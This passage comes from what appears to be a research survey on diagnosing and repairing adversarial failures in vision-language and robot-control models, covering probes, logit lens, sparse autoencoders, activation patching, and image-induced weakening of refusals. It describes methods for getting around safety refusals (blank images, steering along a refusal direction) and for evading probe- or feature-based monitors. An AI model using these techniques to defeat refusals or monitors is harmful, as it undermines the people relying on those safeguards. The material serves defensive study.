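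where z_n is the label of image n. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the result is the probe's accuracy on images left out of the fitting. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses probes at each layer to separate failures of perception, where the encoder does not represent the information, from failures of extraction, where the language model does not make use of it. If a probe on the connector's output still detects the pedestrian in the perturbed photograph, missing information cannot explain the answer "No".

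A probe trained on clean images may fail on perturbed ones only because the attack has moved their vectors outside the range the probe was trained on. Training it on perturbed images avoids that problem, but the probe may then learn to recognise traces of the attack.

Trying every layer and reporting only the best one also inflates the result. On 200 test images, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of 28 independent probes would typically score about 57%. Layers in one model are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) avoids this inflation by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring the probe on another.

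A low probe score also needs a control, because the probe itself may be weak. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) compares 83 images where Qwen3-VL's answers hardly responded to the visual evidence with images where they did respond. Probes on the encoders of six models reached 0.86–0.91 on the comparison images, so weak probes cannot explain lower scores on the 83.

### Information that the model does not use

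With Yang and colleagues' book covers, a decoder could recover information that the model did not use. An attack can produce the same result. Suppose the language model's answer depends on only one number in a layer's vector, h₁, and "Yes" wins when h₁ is positive. Training has also left a copy of the same information in h₂, which no later part of the model uses. Both are 1 for the clean photograph. The attack changes h₁ to −1 and leaves h₂ at 1. The model answers "No", but a probe that gives all its weight to h₂ still detects the pedestrian. PGD is likely to produce this outcome because the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to h₂ is zero, so changing h₂ does not help the attack.

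*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports that a probe could detect geometric relations that language models did not express in their answers, even with no attacker involved. Correcting for the models' preference for certain label words narrowed this gap but did not close it. Light fine-tuning also helped, but it can change both the information in a model and how the model uses it, so the improvement does not show which step was missing.

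Probe accuracy can also rise when information is removed. Ro and colleagues split the features of CLIP's patch vectors into those that stayed in place under the one-patch shift and those that moved. For LLaVA-1.5's encoder, removing the features that moved raised a probe's ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.1%, and removing those that stayed in place raised it to 82.9%. Subtracting part of a vector cannot add information about the image, so probe accuracy partly reflects how easily a linear classifier can use the information the vector contains.

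Probes can find information that a model doesn't use, and comparing probes at several points in the model partly addresses this problem. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) does this for five variants of a model that feeds image vectors back into its own reasoning. Across the variants, probe accuracy at the point where the model produces its answer rose and fell with task accuracy, but probe accuracy on the fed-back vectors did not. Agreement across variants is better evidence that the model uses the information than one high probe score, but it is still a correlation across only five variants.

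### Reading layers through the output vocabulary

The logit lens needs no training. A language model ends by multiplying its last residual-stream vector by a matrix U, which gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an earlier layer l:

$$\text{logits}_l = U h_l.$$

Its output is a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position. For the failed photograph, researchers could look for the layer where "person" drops down the list at the pedestrian's patches, or where "No" first ranks above "Yes" at the position just before the answer.

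The method was designed for text, and *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* calls it surprising that the method works on visual tokens. In the late layers, the top-ranked tokens often described the object in the corresponding patch, but the depth at which this happens varies. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches of a plate gave uninformative tokens until the middle layers, then "plate", "white" and "round", while patches of a hat and a bowl gave the right word from the start. Uninformative tokens in an early layer are therefore poor evidence that an attack has removed the object.

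*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) interprets the logit lens scores as the model's description of a patch. *LatentLens* (2026) disputes this because the matrix U, which produces the scores, was trained to predict the next token, not to name the current one. At a patch showing a couch, the logit lens gave "potato", a plausible next word after "couch". *LatentLens* instead finds the text representations closest to the patch's vector, which gave accurate descriptions at every layer in its examples. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never rank near the top.

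### Internal corruption and the final answer

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to study attacks that seem to change a model's internal activity but not its answer. They attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 COCO photographs with a budget of 16/255, aiming for the caption "A coconut." They first ran 500 steps of PGD against the vision encoder alone, then 500 more through the whole model with teacher forcing, which computes each target token's probability given the preceding target tokens.

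Pixel properties hardly predicted the result of the first stage. A measure of object texture designed for older image classifiers had a correlation of −0.05 with the loss, and nine image features together explained about 7% of the variation. The type of object seemed to matter more. Between 50% and 67% of the trucks and trains were susceptible, while none of the birds or beds were.

The researchers divided the images into three groups. The first-stage loss fell below 0.5 for 38 "susceptible" images, where the word "coconut" appeared in the model's free answer, and for nine "gap" images, where it did not. The loss stayed at 0.5 or above for the remaining 153 "resistant" images. The researchers followed the rank of "coconut" among the 152,064 vocabulary tokens from the merger (the model's connector) through the 28 layers of the language model. A lower rank is closer to the attacker's target.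 The clean ranks below were calculated from the reported changes.

| Group | Images | Rank after the merger, clean → attacked | Rank at the last layer, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 38 | 14,438 → 8,714 | 18,978 → 15,224 |
| Gap | 9 | 12,532 → 10,258 | 20,404 → 17,172 |
| Resistant | 50 of the 153 | 12,190 → 8,571 | 18,207 → 19,787 |

After the merger, the attack had raised the rank of "coconut" in every group. For the resistant images, this effect reversed at around layers 15–18, and by the last layer "coconut" ranked lower than it had without an attack. The resistant and susceptible groups differed significantly (p < 0.001). Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all images to a similar degree and that the language model then amplifies or suppresses the corruption. If they are right, protecting only the encoder is probably not enough.

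The groups do not support that conclusion well. The resistant images are defined as those on which the attack against the encoder did not reach its own threshold, so their resistance may begin in the encoder. The definition also does not take into account the model's answers to them. The nine gap images fit the paper's title best, but even for these, "coconut" ranked higher at the last layer than it did without the attack. The susceptible group does not show clear amplification either, since its shift shrank from 5,724 places to 3,754. All these ranks are thousands of places from the top, and the merger comes before the layers where the logit lens is most reliable.

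Another result conflicts with the claim that the attack brought the teacher-forced loss close to zero. With "A" already in place, "coconut" ranked 3,488th for all 200 images, with and without the attack. A token at that rank has a probability of at most 1/3,488, and so a loss of at least 8.2. Even if the other two target tokens had no loss, the average would be at least 2.7. Either one of the measurements is wrong or the two used different contexts. Arokiaraj and colleagues call the constant rank a property of the architecture. But a model that uses its visual input would be unlikely to rank "coconut" identically for a train and a bed, and accidentally leaving the image out of the measurement would produce the same constant rank.

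A linear probe on the average visual token after the merger separated susceptible from resistant images with an AUC of 0.858 under attack and 0.630 without it. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random susceptible image above a random resistant one, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers warn that the result may be circular, because the first-stage loss that defines the groups comes from the same representation the probe uses. Taken at face value, the result also counts against their main claim, since it means the encoder's output already differs between the groups.

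They describe the logit-lens and probe results as correlational and limit their claims to one model and one target caption. The results therefore do not rule out Malik and colleagues' contrary view that the damage in LLaVA occurs mainly through the encoder. But the nine gap images show that an attack can move the visual tokens towards a target without putting the target word in the answer. A monitor that treats every internal shift as a failure would raise false alarms on such images.

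### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

A probe needs a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from activations without labels. Given a vector h, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and its training minimises

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|.$$

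The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of h. The second penalises active features, so most entries of z are zero. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest entries. Researchers usually name a feature after the images that activate it most. Comparing z for the clean and perturbed street photographs could show which named features disappeared and which became active.

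In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, turning vectors of 768 numbers into 49,152 features. About 300 to 700 features were active for a typical patch, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in the language model GPT-2. Comparing two images may therefore involve hundreds of features per patch.

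Joseph and colleagues tested which features affect CLIP's output by setting one feature at a time to a high value for all patches and measuring how the match between image and text shifted across 5,000 words. Their score is 1 if all the probability moves to a single word and 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words. They counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten equally favoured words. In the deeper layers, 10–15% of features were steerable. At layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 sampled features were steerable, and about 100 of those moved nearly all the probability to one concept.

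A similar proportion of CLIP's own neurons were steerable, so the gain comes from having many more features than neurons. In samples of a quarter of each, features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words and neurons to about 50. The score measures how concentrated the effect is, not whether the favoured words belong together, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would still pass. The other 85–90% may still be meaningful, but act only in combination or match concepts missing from the word list.

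The same researchers used the features to defend CLIP against misleading text written onto images. They found 495 features that were more active on images with such text, or that pointed in a similar direction, and set them to zero in the last layer. Accuracy on three collections of attacked images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the features are related to written text, but weaker evidence that suppressing them is a good defence, because nobody chose the text to get around the suppressed features and CLIP was only classifying images. Features may also be useful in models that write text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found features in LLaVA-1.5 that responded to the same concept in images and text, but its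 evidence consists of examples.

A feature's name can still be wrong. Ro and colleagues point out that a "dog" feature may respond to the whole animal or only to fur. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) argues that the measures used to diagnose training do not test whether features match meaningful concepts. One way to check a name is to change the feature and reconstruct the visual difference this makes, as *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does, instead of relying on the images that activate the feature most.

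### Do sparse features stay stable under attack?

A tool for diagnosing attacks is little use if the attack can also change the tool's output. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks on text could change the sparse features of language models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. They replaced or added a single token in a prompt, choosing the token to change the features as much as possible, and measured what share of the most active features stayed the same.

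For Gemma 2 9B, one token reduced this overlap with the original prompt to roughly 20–30% and could nearly double the overlap with an unrelated prompt. In tests that aimed to switch individual features on or off, over 60% of the selected features could be manipulated, and about 90% in the tests that switched them off.

Probes fitted directly to the models' activations changed far less. Li and colleagues trained them to detect four broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful, and the share of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points on the altered prompts. The researchers conclude that the underlying representation stayed largely intact and that the sparse features are fragile. But their attack targeted only the features, and one aimed at the probes might have worked as well. The comparison therefore shows that an attacker can corrupt a sparse-feature monitor without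 disturbing the model much, but not that a probe is a safer monitor.

Some of the instability occurs without an attack. Replacing one word with a synonym cut the overlap in active features to between 66% and 73%, although it never switched the individually selected features on or off. Small differences in the list of active features are therefore weak evidence of tampering.

Evidence on images comes from models simpler than vision-language models. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions must overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, raising one feature by 1 also raises the reading of the other by 0.2. An attacker can get the same effect by raising 20 features that each overlap this much with the target by 0.05 each. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*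 (2025) demonstrates such attacks in a toy model with seven classes in two dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports results from sparse autoencoders trained on ResNet18, an image classifier. PGD images activated 1.1 to 1.3 times as many features as clean images in the early layers and 2.8 times as many in the deepest layer tested. An unusually high count could serve as a warning of an attack, but an attacker could keep the count low by adding it to the loss.

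Li and colleagues suggest using attacks like theirs to identify and filter out unstable features, and say their results are not a reason to reject sparse autoencoders. About 70% of the features that Ro and colleagues learned from CLIP ViT-B/16 stayed in place under the one-patch shift, which gives some reason to think that enough features would remain after filtering. But a feature that survives a harmless shift may still fail under PGD.

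Sparsity can also be built into the model from the start. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP with 55,296 output features, of which an average of 0.66% were active. The model did as well as an ordinary version on image classification (75.6% against 75.1%) but not on pairing images with captions. The images that activated a given feature were more alike than with earlier sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to fine-tuning. A monitor, though, needs features that keep their meaning when an attacker optimises an image against them, and Qin and colleagues compared accuracy and clarity only on images that had not been optimised this way.

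## Testing a diagnosis by intervening inside the model

Probes and other observational tools do not identify which part of the model's activity caused the answer "No". To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two inputs that lead to different answers but are otherwise as similar as possible. The clean street photograph and its perturbed copy suit this well, because the question is the same and both images produce the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs, which for the photograph would be:

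1. Run the model on the clean photograph and save its activations.
2. Run it on the perturbed photograph and record the answer.
3. Run it on the perturbed photograph again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value. This could be the output of one attention head, or the residual stream at one layer and position. The later layers then compute with the replacement.

The usual measure is the logit difference D, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", which is the same quantity as the score in the linear example. The share of the clean answer that returns is

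$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{attacked}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it restores the clean value of D. In that example, D was 1.67 for the clean photograph and −0.69 after the attack. Suppose that copying the clean activity at the pedestrian's image patches in one layer raises D to 0.96. Then R is 1.65/2.36, or 0.70, and "Yes" is again more probable than "No", with probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.26. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where copying the clean activity restores D most.

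The choice of corrupted input affects the map of which components matter. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with a gentler corruption on factual questions, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In the language model GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with replacement. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. A PGD perturbation might do the same, so a map made with one attack may not hold for another.

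### Necessary and sufficient activity

Copying clean activity into the attacked run tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying attacked activity into the clean run tests whether the clean activity was necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests can give different results.

Suppose two attention heads pass on information about the pedestrian. If either head is enough for the model to answer "Yes", restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. If the model needs both, corrupting either one removes that answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as evidence that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but that inference fails when the model needs both heads, because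 the patched head held part of the information.

Backup components also complicate the necessity test. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where other components compensated for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution, so disabling it changed the output by only 30% of that contribution.

A sufficiency test can also succeed trivially. In LLaVA, later layers receive only the residual stream, so if researchers replace it at every position in any one layer with its clean values, the model has to reproduce the clean answer. Full recovery from such a patch is therefore no evidence that the layer is special.

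### Why the control should be a random change

A patch can raise R without restoring any information. Suppose it damages the model so badly that "Yes" and "No" both fall to a probability of 0.01. D is then 0 and R is 0.69/2.36, or 0.29. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive, which occurs because a corrupted run starts with a high probability on the wrong answer and indiscriminate damage lowers it. They advise checking each answer's probability separately. Here that check would expose the damage, since "Yes" fell from 0.32 to 0.01.

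A random change of equal size is a more general control. If the patch moves an activation from h to h_c, researchers instead add a random vector of length ‖h_c − h‖ to h, and repeat this with many such vectors. The sizes have to match because a larger change usually does more damage, whatever its direction. If the real patch gives an R of 0.70 and the random ones average 0.29, only the difference of 0.41 is evidence for the diagnosis.

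This control matters especially for adversarial images, because random noise in the image restored much of LLaVA's performance in tests by Malik and colleagues. An internal edit could help in the same way, and its success would then be weak evidence about the edited component's role.

Random directions can also be too weak a control, because most directions in a vector of thousands of numbers hardly affect the answer. A stricter control is to copy in the activation from an unrelated clean photograph. For an experiment that disables attention heads, the equivalent control is to disable the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

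### A blue banana that the model calls yellow

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, asked whether a model that calls a blue banana yellow fails to detect the colour or detects it but does not use it in its answer. They used 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours and 727 examples with unusual relative sizes. In these examples, the image conflicts with what the model has learned about such objects. The inputs are not optimised perturbations, so the results do not show what information survives an attack.

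The study covered ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the seven smaller ones, probes detected the colour a tenth of the way through the layers, with an AUC above 0.86. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between pictures that the model later got right and wrong. Across those seven models, success correlated strongly (0.847) with the gap between the two colours' final logits, but not with the strength of the colour signal in earlier layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour but fail in "arbitration" between the image and prior knowledge. The logit correlation adds little support for this conclusion, because they count an answer as a success when the image's colour has the higher final logit.

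They then patched nine of the models, using 100 pictures for each, by copying activity from a run on the ordinary yellow banana into a run on the blue one. Replacing the activity at every position changed 60–84% of all answers from the colour shown to the usual colour, while replacing it at only the last position changed 0–1%. Replacing it at only the image positions produced 70–101% of the full effect, and replacing it at only the text positions changed at most 2% of answers.

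The 60–84% figure is weak evidence about the chosen layers, because replacing every position should produce the yellow banana's answer at any layer. The image-only result is more informative, since it suggests that the colour information was still mostly at the image positions at that depth. That would also explain why patching the last position did so little. But all these patches were designed to turn correct answers into wrong ones. None tested whether restoring some activity would correct a wrong answer, so the explanation of the failures still depends on the probes.

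In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) tried to correct errors that three models made on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. For 68–91% of the errors, the correct answer ranked first somewhere in the middle layers. Zhang copied in activity at single positions from images about which the models had answered correctly. Copying at any one layer and position corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the correct answer can be read from the middle layers but does not influence the output.

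The design makes that result almost inevitable. Zhang required the two images to have opposite correct answers, to avoid simply transplanting an answer. If the model wrongly answers "No" for one image, the correct answer for the other must be "No". There is no clear reason why copying activity from one "No" run into another would produce a "Yes".

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same image in both runs and changing only whether the prompt asks for what the picture shows or for prior knowledge. It then copies activity between the runs in both directions. Because both runs contain the same visual information, any effect should come from the parts of the model that choose between the image and prior knowledge.

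Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for recoloured and ordinary pictures, then added that direction at every position. On 293 recoloured pictures not used to compute the direction, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.4% for LLaVA-1.5, from 83.6% to 87.0% for InternVL2 and from 88.4% to 91.8% for Qwen2-VL. A version that adjusted sparse features reached 88.1%, 87.4% and 90.4%, in the same order. With the first method, LLaVA improved on six answers and got worse on two, which could easily be chance. The improved scores are also for the best of five layers on those same pictures, so they are probably too high.

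The diagnosis did not reliably predict where the repair would work. InternVL2 gained 3.4 to 3.8 points from changes at layer 3, but no more than 0.3 from changes at the layer where the image's answer reportedly overtakes the usual one. The researchers infer that a repair has to act before the conflict between the two answers is resolved. They did not test a random direction of equal length as a control, so it is hard to know how much the particular direction of the change mattered.

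It is unknown whether the intervention harms the model's performance on ordinary images. It could, because the added direction points away from ordinary pictures and might make the model call a yellow banana blue. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues don't report an adaptive attack either.

### Disabling the heads that read text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (*Dyslexify*, 2025) studied attacks that write a wrong label on an image. They disabled the attention heads in CLIP that pass this text to the class token. Probes for the written word were weak in the early layers and improved sharply in the second half of the network. The researchers then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, the share of the class token's attention to image patches that fell on the text.

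They went through the heads from the highest share to the lowest, and kept a head on the list if disabling it improved accuracy on images with misleading labels. They stopped if accuracy on ordinary images fell by a percentage point or if ten heads in a row failed this test. They disabled a head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, without retraining.

A separate intervention supports the diagnosis. The researchers varied how much attention the chosen heads gave to the class token instead of the image patches. The attacks weakened as that share rose and strengthened as it fell. This result is better causal evidence than the attention scores alone.

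The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 object classes, and on a separate word-reading test. The blurring column gives results for a simple alternative that uses a text detector to find text and blurs it before CLIP processes the image.

| CLIP model | Heads disabled | Misleading labels, before → after | Misleading labels, blurring instead | Ordinary images, before → after | Reading words, before → after |
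|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

In this case the diagnosis led to a substantial repair. Disabling the heads also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographs with misleading sticky notes. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, written labels cut accuracy on one melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling the heads brought it back to 81.4%. The repaired models recognized objects in clean images almost as well as before, but they became much worse at reading text, and Hufe and colleagues advise against using them where text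 recognition is useful.

Blurring did better than disabling the heads on misleading labels for all five models, and it requires no knowledge of CLIP's internals. But it has to run on every image, whereas disabling the heads adds no computation at inference.

Hufe and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Their procedure selects a head for removal only if removing it helps on a training set of attacked images, so some improvement on similar images is to be expected from the selection alone. A proper control would apply the same rule to heads in a random order. The sticky-note results are stronger evidence because those photographs were not used to select the heads.

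Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack either, arguing that this isn't feasible because text attacks are not differentiable. That reason is unconvincing because an attacker could try different wordings, fonts, sizes and positions and keep whatever worked, without using gradients. They also note that someone could design inputs to draw more attention from the text-reading heads.

The repair may also do little for a vision-language model such as LLaVA. It protects CLIP's class token, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which still contain the text information. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit and did not test LLaVA.

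### Suppressing a patch in models that control robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers commonly build them on a vision-language model, according to *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, on ten simulated tasks. For each model, they optimised one visible patch to push the robot's actions away from the correct ones.

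They trained sparse autoencoders on activity from clean runs, then switched the patch on and off and looked for the feature that followed its presence most consistently. A separate probe estimates whether the patch is in view. If the probe detects it, the defence changes the vector h at each input position to

$$h' = h - \lambda z d,$$

where z is the feature's activation, d is its direction and λ sets the strength. With z = 4 and λ = 0.25, the defence subtracts d once. If the probe detects nothing, h stays the same.

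In the main tests, the patch appeared for three or ten intervals of ten frames each. With π0.5, the probe detected 82–85% of the frames containing the patch and raised false alarms on less than 1% of the others. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, with 500 runs per main setting.

| Patch in view | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, with probe | π0.5, always suppressing | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, with probe | SmolVLA, always suppressing |
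|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 36.6 | 19.0 |
| Three intervals | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Ten intervals | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Throughout | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The repair based on this diagnosis helped modestly against an intermittent patch. If the runs are treated as independent, only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% exceeds two standard errors. The repair preserved clean performance for π0.5 but reduced it by 4.8 points for SmolVLA. Suppressing the feature all the time reduced performance much more, so the feature was not specific to the attack. It also contributed to normal control, or at least the robot could not work properly without it.

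The results were better against an unoptimised picture of a robot gripper. With ten intervals, this picture cut π0.5's success to 4.4%, and a defence with a probe trained for the picture raised success to 33.6%. Perhaps a second gripper confuses a model that has to locate the real one. The defence in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) has a related difficulty. It uses gradients to find a patch and mask its tokens, but the gradients also highlight the real robot.

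For π0.5 with ten intervals, Horiba and colleagues also suppressed randomly chosen features as a control, using the same probe and strength setting. Suppressing the selected feature gave the highest success rate, but suppressing some random features also beat having no defence, so part of the gain may not depend on the diagnosis. The amount subtracted was also not fully matched, because it depends on how active a feature is. Only 12 features are active at a time in π0.5's autoencoder, so many random choices may have changed little or nothing.

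They report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the defence could optimise the patch to disrupt the robot while keeping the probe's score below its threshold. The probe for the optimised patch detected every patch of random noise, but only 6% of plain white patches and 2% of plain black ones. An attacker could also get around the defence more simply by leaving the patch in view, such as a sticker on a table. The defence then lowered π0.5's success from 12.4% to 9.0%. Even perfect detection could not help, because suppressing the feature in every frame lowered success further, to 7.4%.

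## Why an image can weaken a model's refusals

An attacker can sometimes get past a model's refusals by attaching a blank image, without optimising anything. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,110 harmful requests and used another language model to judge the answers. With the text alone, 1.91% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 56.87% with a blank image and 61.53% with an ordinary photograph. The photographs were harmless and the text already stated each request in full, so the model did not need the images to comply.

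The effect was smaller for prompts that people had written to get around refusals. Adding a blank image to these prompts raised the share of unsafe responses from 12.73% to 23.94%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals to how developers assemble these models. The language model learns to refuse from text, while the vision encoder is trained separately. An image then moves the language model's internal state away from the states in which it learned to refuse.

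### The refusal direction

In text-only chat models, refusing seems to depend on a small part of the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes a vector r, the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Removing the component of every activation along r made the models answer harmful requests they had nearly always refused, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones.

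Later work complicates the claim that there is only one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research that separates a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal and found that a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful.

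### Measuring the shift and subtracting it

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, define the image-conditioning shift for a prompt x at one layer as

$$\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{image}}(x) - h_{\text{text}}(x),$$

where both terms are residual-stream vectors for the same prompt, with and without an image. They average this shift over many prompts with harmless images and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. The correction subtracts u from the activation at one layer, multiplied by the length of that prompt's own shift with a harmless image:

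$$\tilde h(x) = h(x) - \|\Delta h(x)\|\,u.$$

The later layers then continue from the corrected vector.

For example, if a model's residual stream held only two numbers, the text-only state might be (1, 1), and an image might move it by (3, 4), a distance of 5, to (4, 5). If the average direction u is (0.8, 0.6), the correction subtracts 5u, or (4, 3), and leaves (0, 2). That is only about 1.4 from the text-only state, because the image's shift and u point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

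In real models, a prompt's shift matches the average direction less closely. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cosine between the two averaged 0.679. By the same arithmetic, if a harmless image's shift had that cosine, the corrected state would still be about 80% as far from the text-only state as it was before the correction. The correction can therefore restore refusals without returning the model to its text-only state.

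Liu and colleagues' method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), uses a similar vector. It takes the difference between the model's state for text alone and its state for the same text with a meaningless image, then adds that difference back at every layer. On their set of harmful requests, this reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 61.53% to 5.41% with one vector for the whole set, and to 3.15% with a separate vector for each prompt. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell by about two points. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.94% of the answers unsafe.

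### Does the model miss the harm or fail to refuse?

The shift could weaken refusals by making a harmful request seem safe. Zou, Kang and colleagues argue for this explanation in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025). They compared requests that included an image with versions that replaced the image with a caption. Probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B separated safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy for the caption versions but only about 65% for the image versions. A probe trained on the caption versions labelled about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe.

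Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that points from unsafe towards safe text. If s is the average activation for safe text minus the average for unsafe text, the corrected state is

$$\hat h = h - \frac{\Delta h\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s,$$

where Δh is now the difference between the image version and the caption version. This keeps the rest of the shift, which may contain useful information about the picture. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests that rely partly on images, it cut the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 70.5% to 43.6% when the images combined pictures with written words.

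Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that the model recognises the harm in a request but does not refuse. They point out that earlier tests moved the harmful part of the request into the image, so the model may not have understood what the user wanted. When they kept the whole request in the text, probes almost perfectly separated harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality.

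The probe results are weaker evidence than they look, because the probes read the last token before the answer, where one would expect some sign of a coming refusal. They may also have picked up differences in subject or style between the harmless and harmful sets. The warnings are better evidence, but they show only that the model had detected the harm by the time it wrote them. Each explanation may hold for different inputs, depending on whether the harmful part is in the text or the picture.

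Wei and colleagues also changed LLaVA's internal state directly. They computed the average difference between its internal states for requests it answered and requests it refused, then added a vector in that direction to the states for refused requests. This turned 67.7–80.1% of the refusals into harmful answers, which is good evidence that the direction influences refusal. It does not show that images weaken refusals only by shifting the internal state in that direction.

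Wei and colleagues retested the two earlier corrections, ShiftDC and CMRM, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with mixed results. ShiftDC cut the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 81.4% to 45.7%, close to the original result. On another benchmark, HADES, the rate fell only from 84.9% to 72.9% with ShiftDC and to 74.5% with CMRM. CMRM also reduced accuracy on ScienceQA from 64.0% to 45.2%, a much larger loss than Liu and colleagues had reported. The retest doesn't settle how well CMRM works, because the studies used different implementations and judges, and Wei and colleagues were comparing the methods with their own.

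### Fifteen tests on five models

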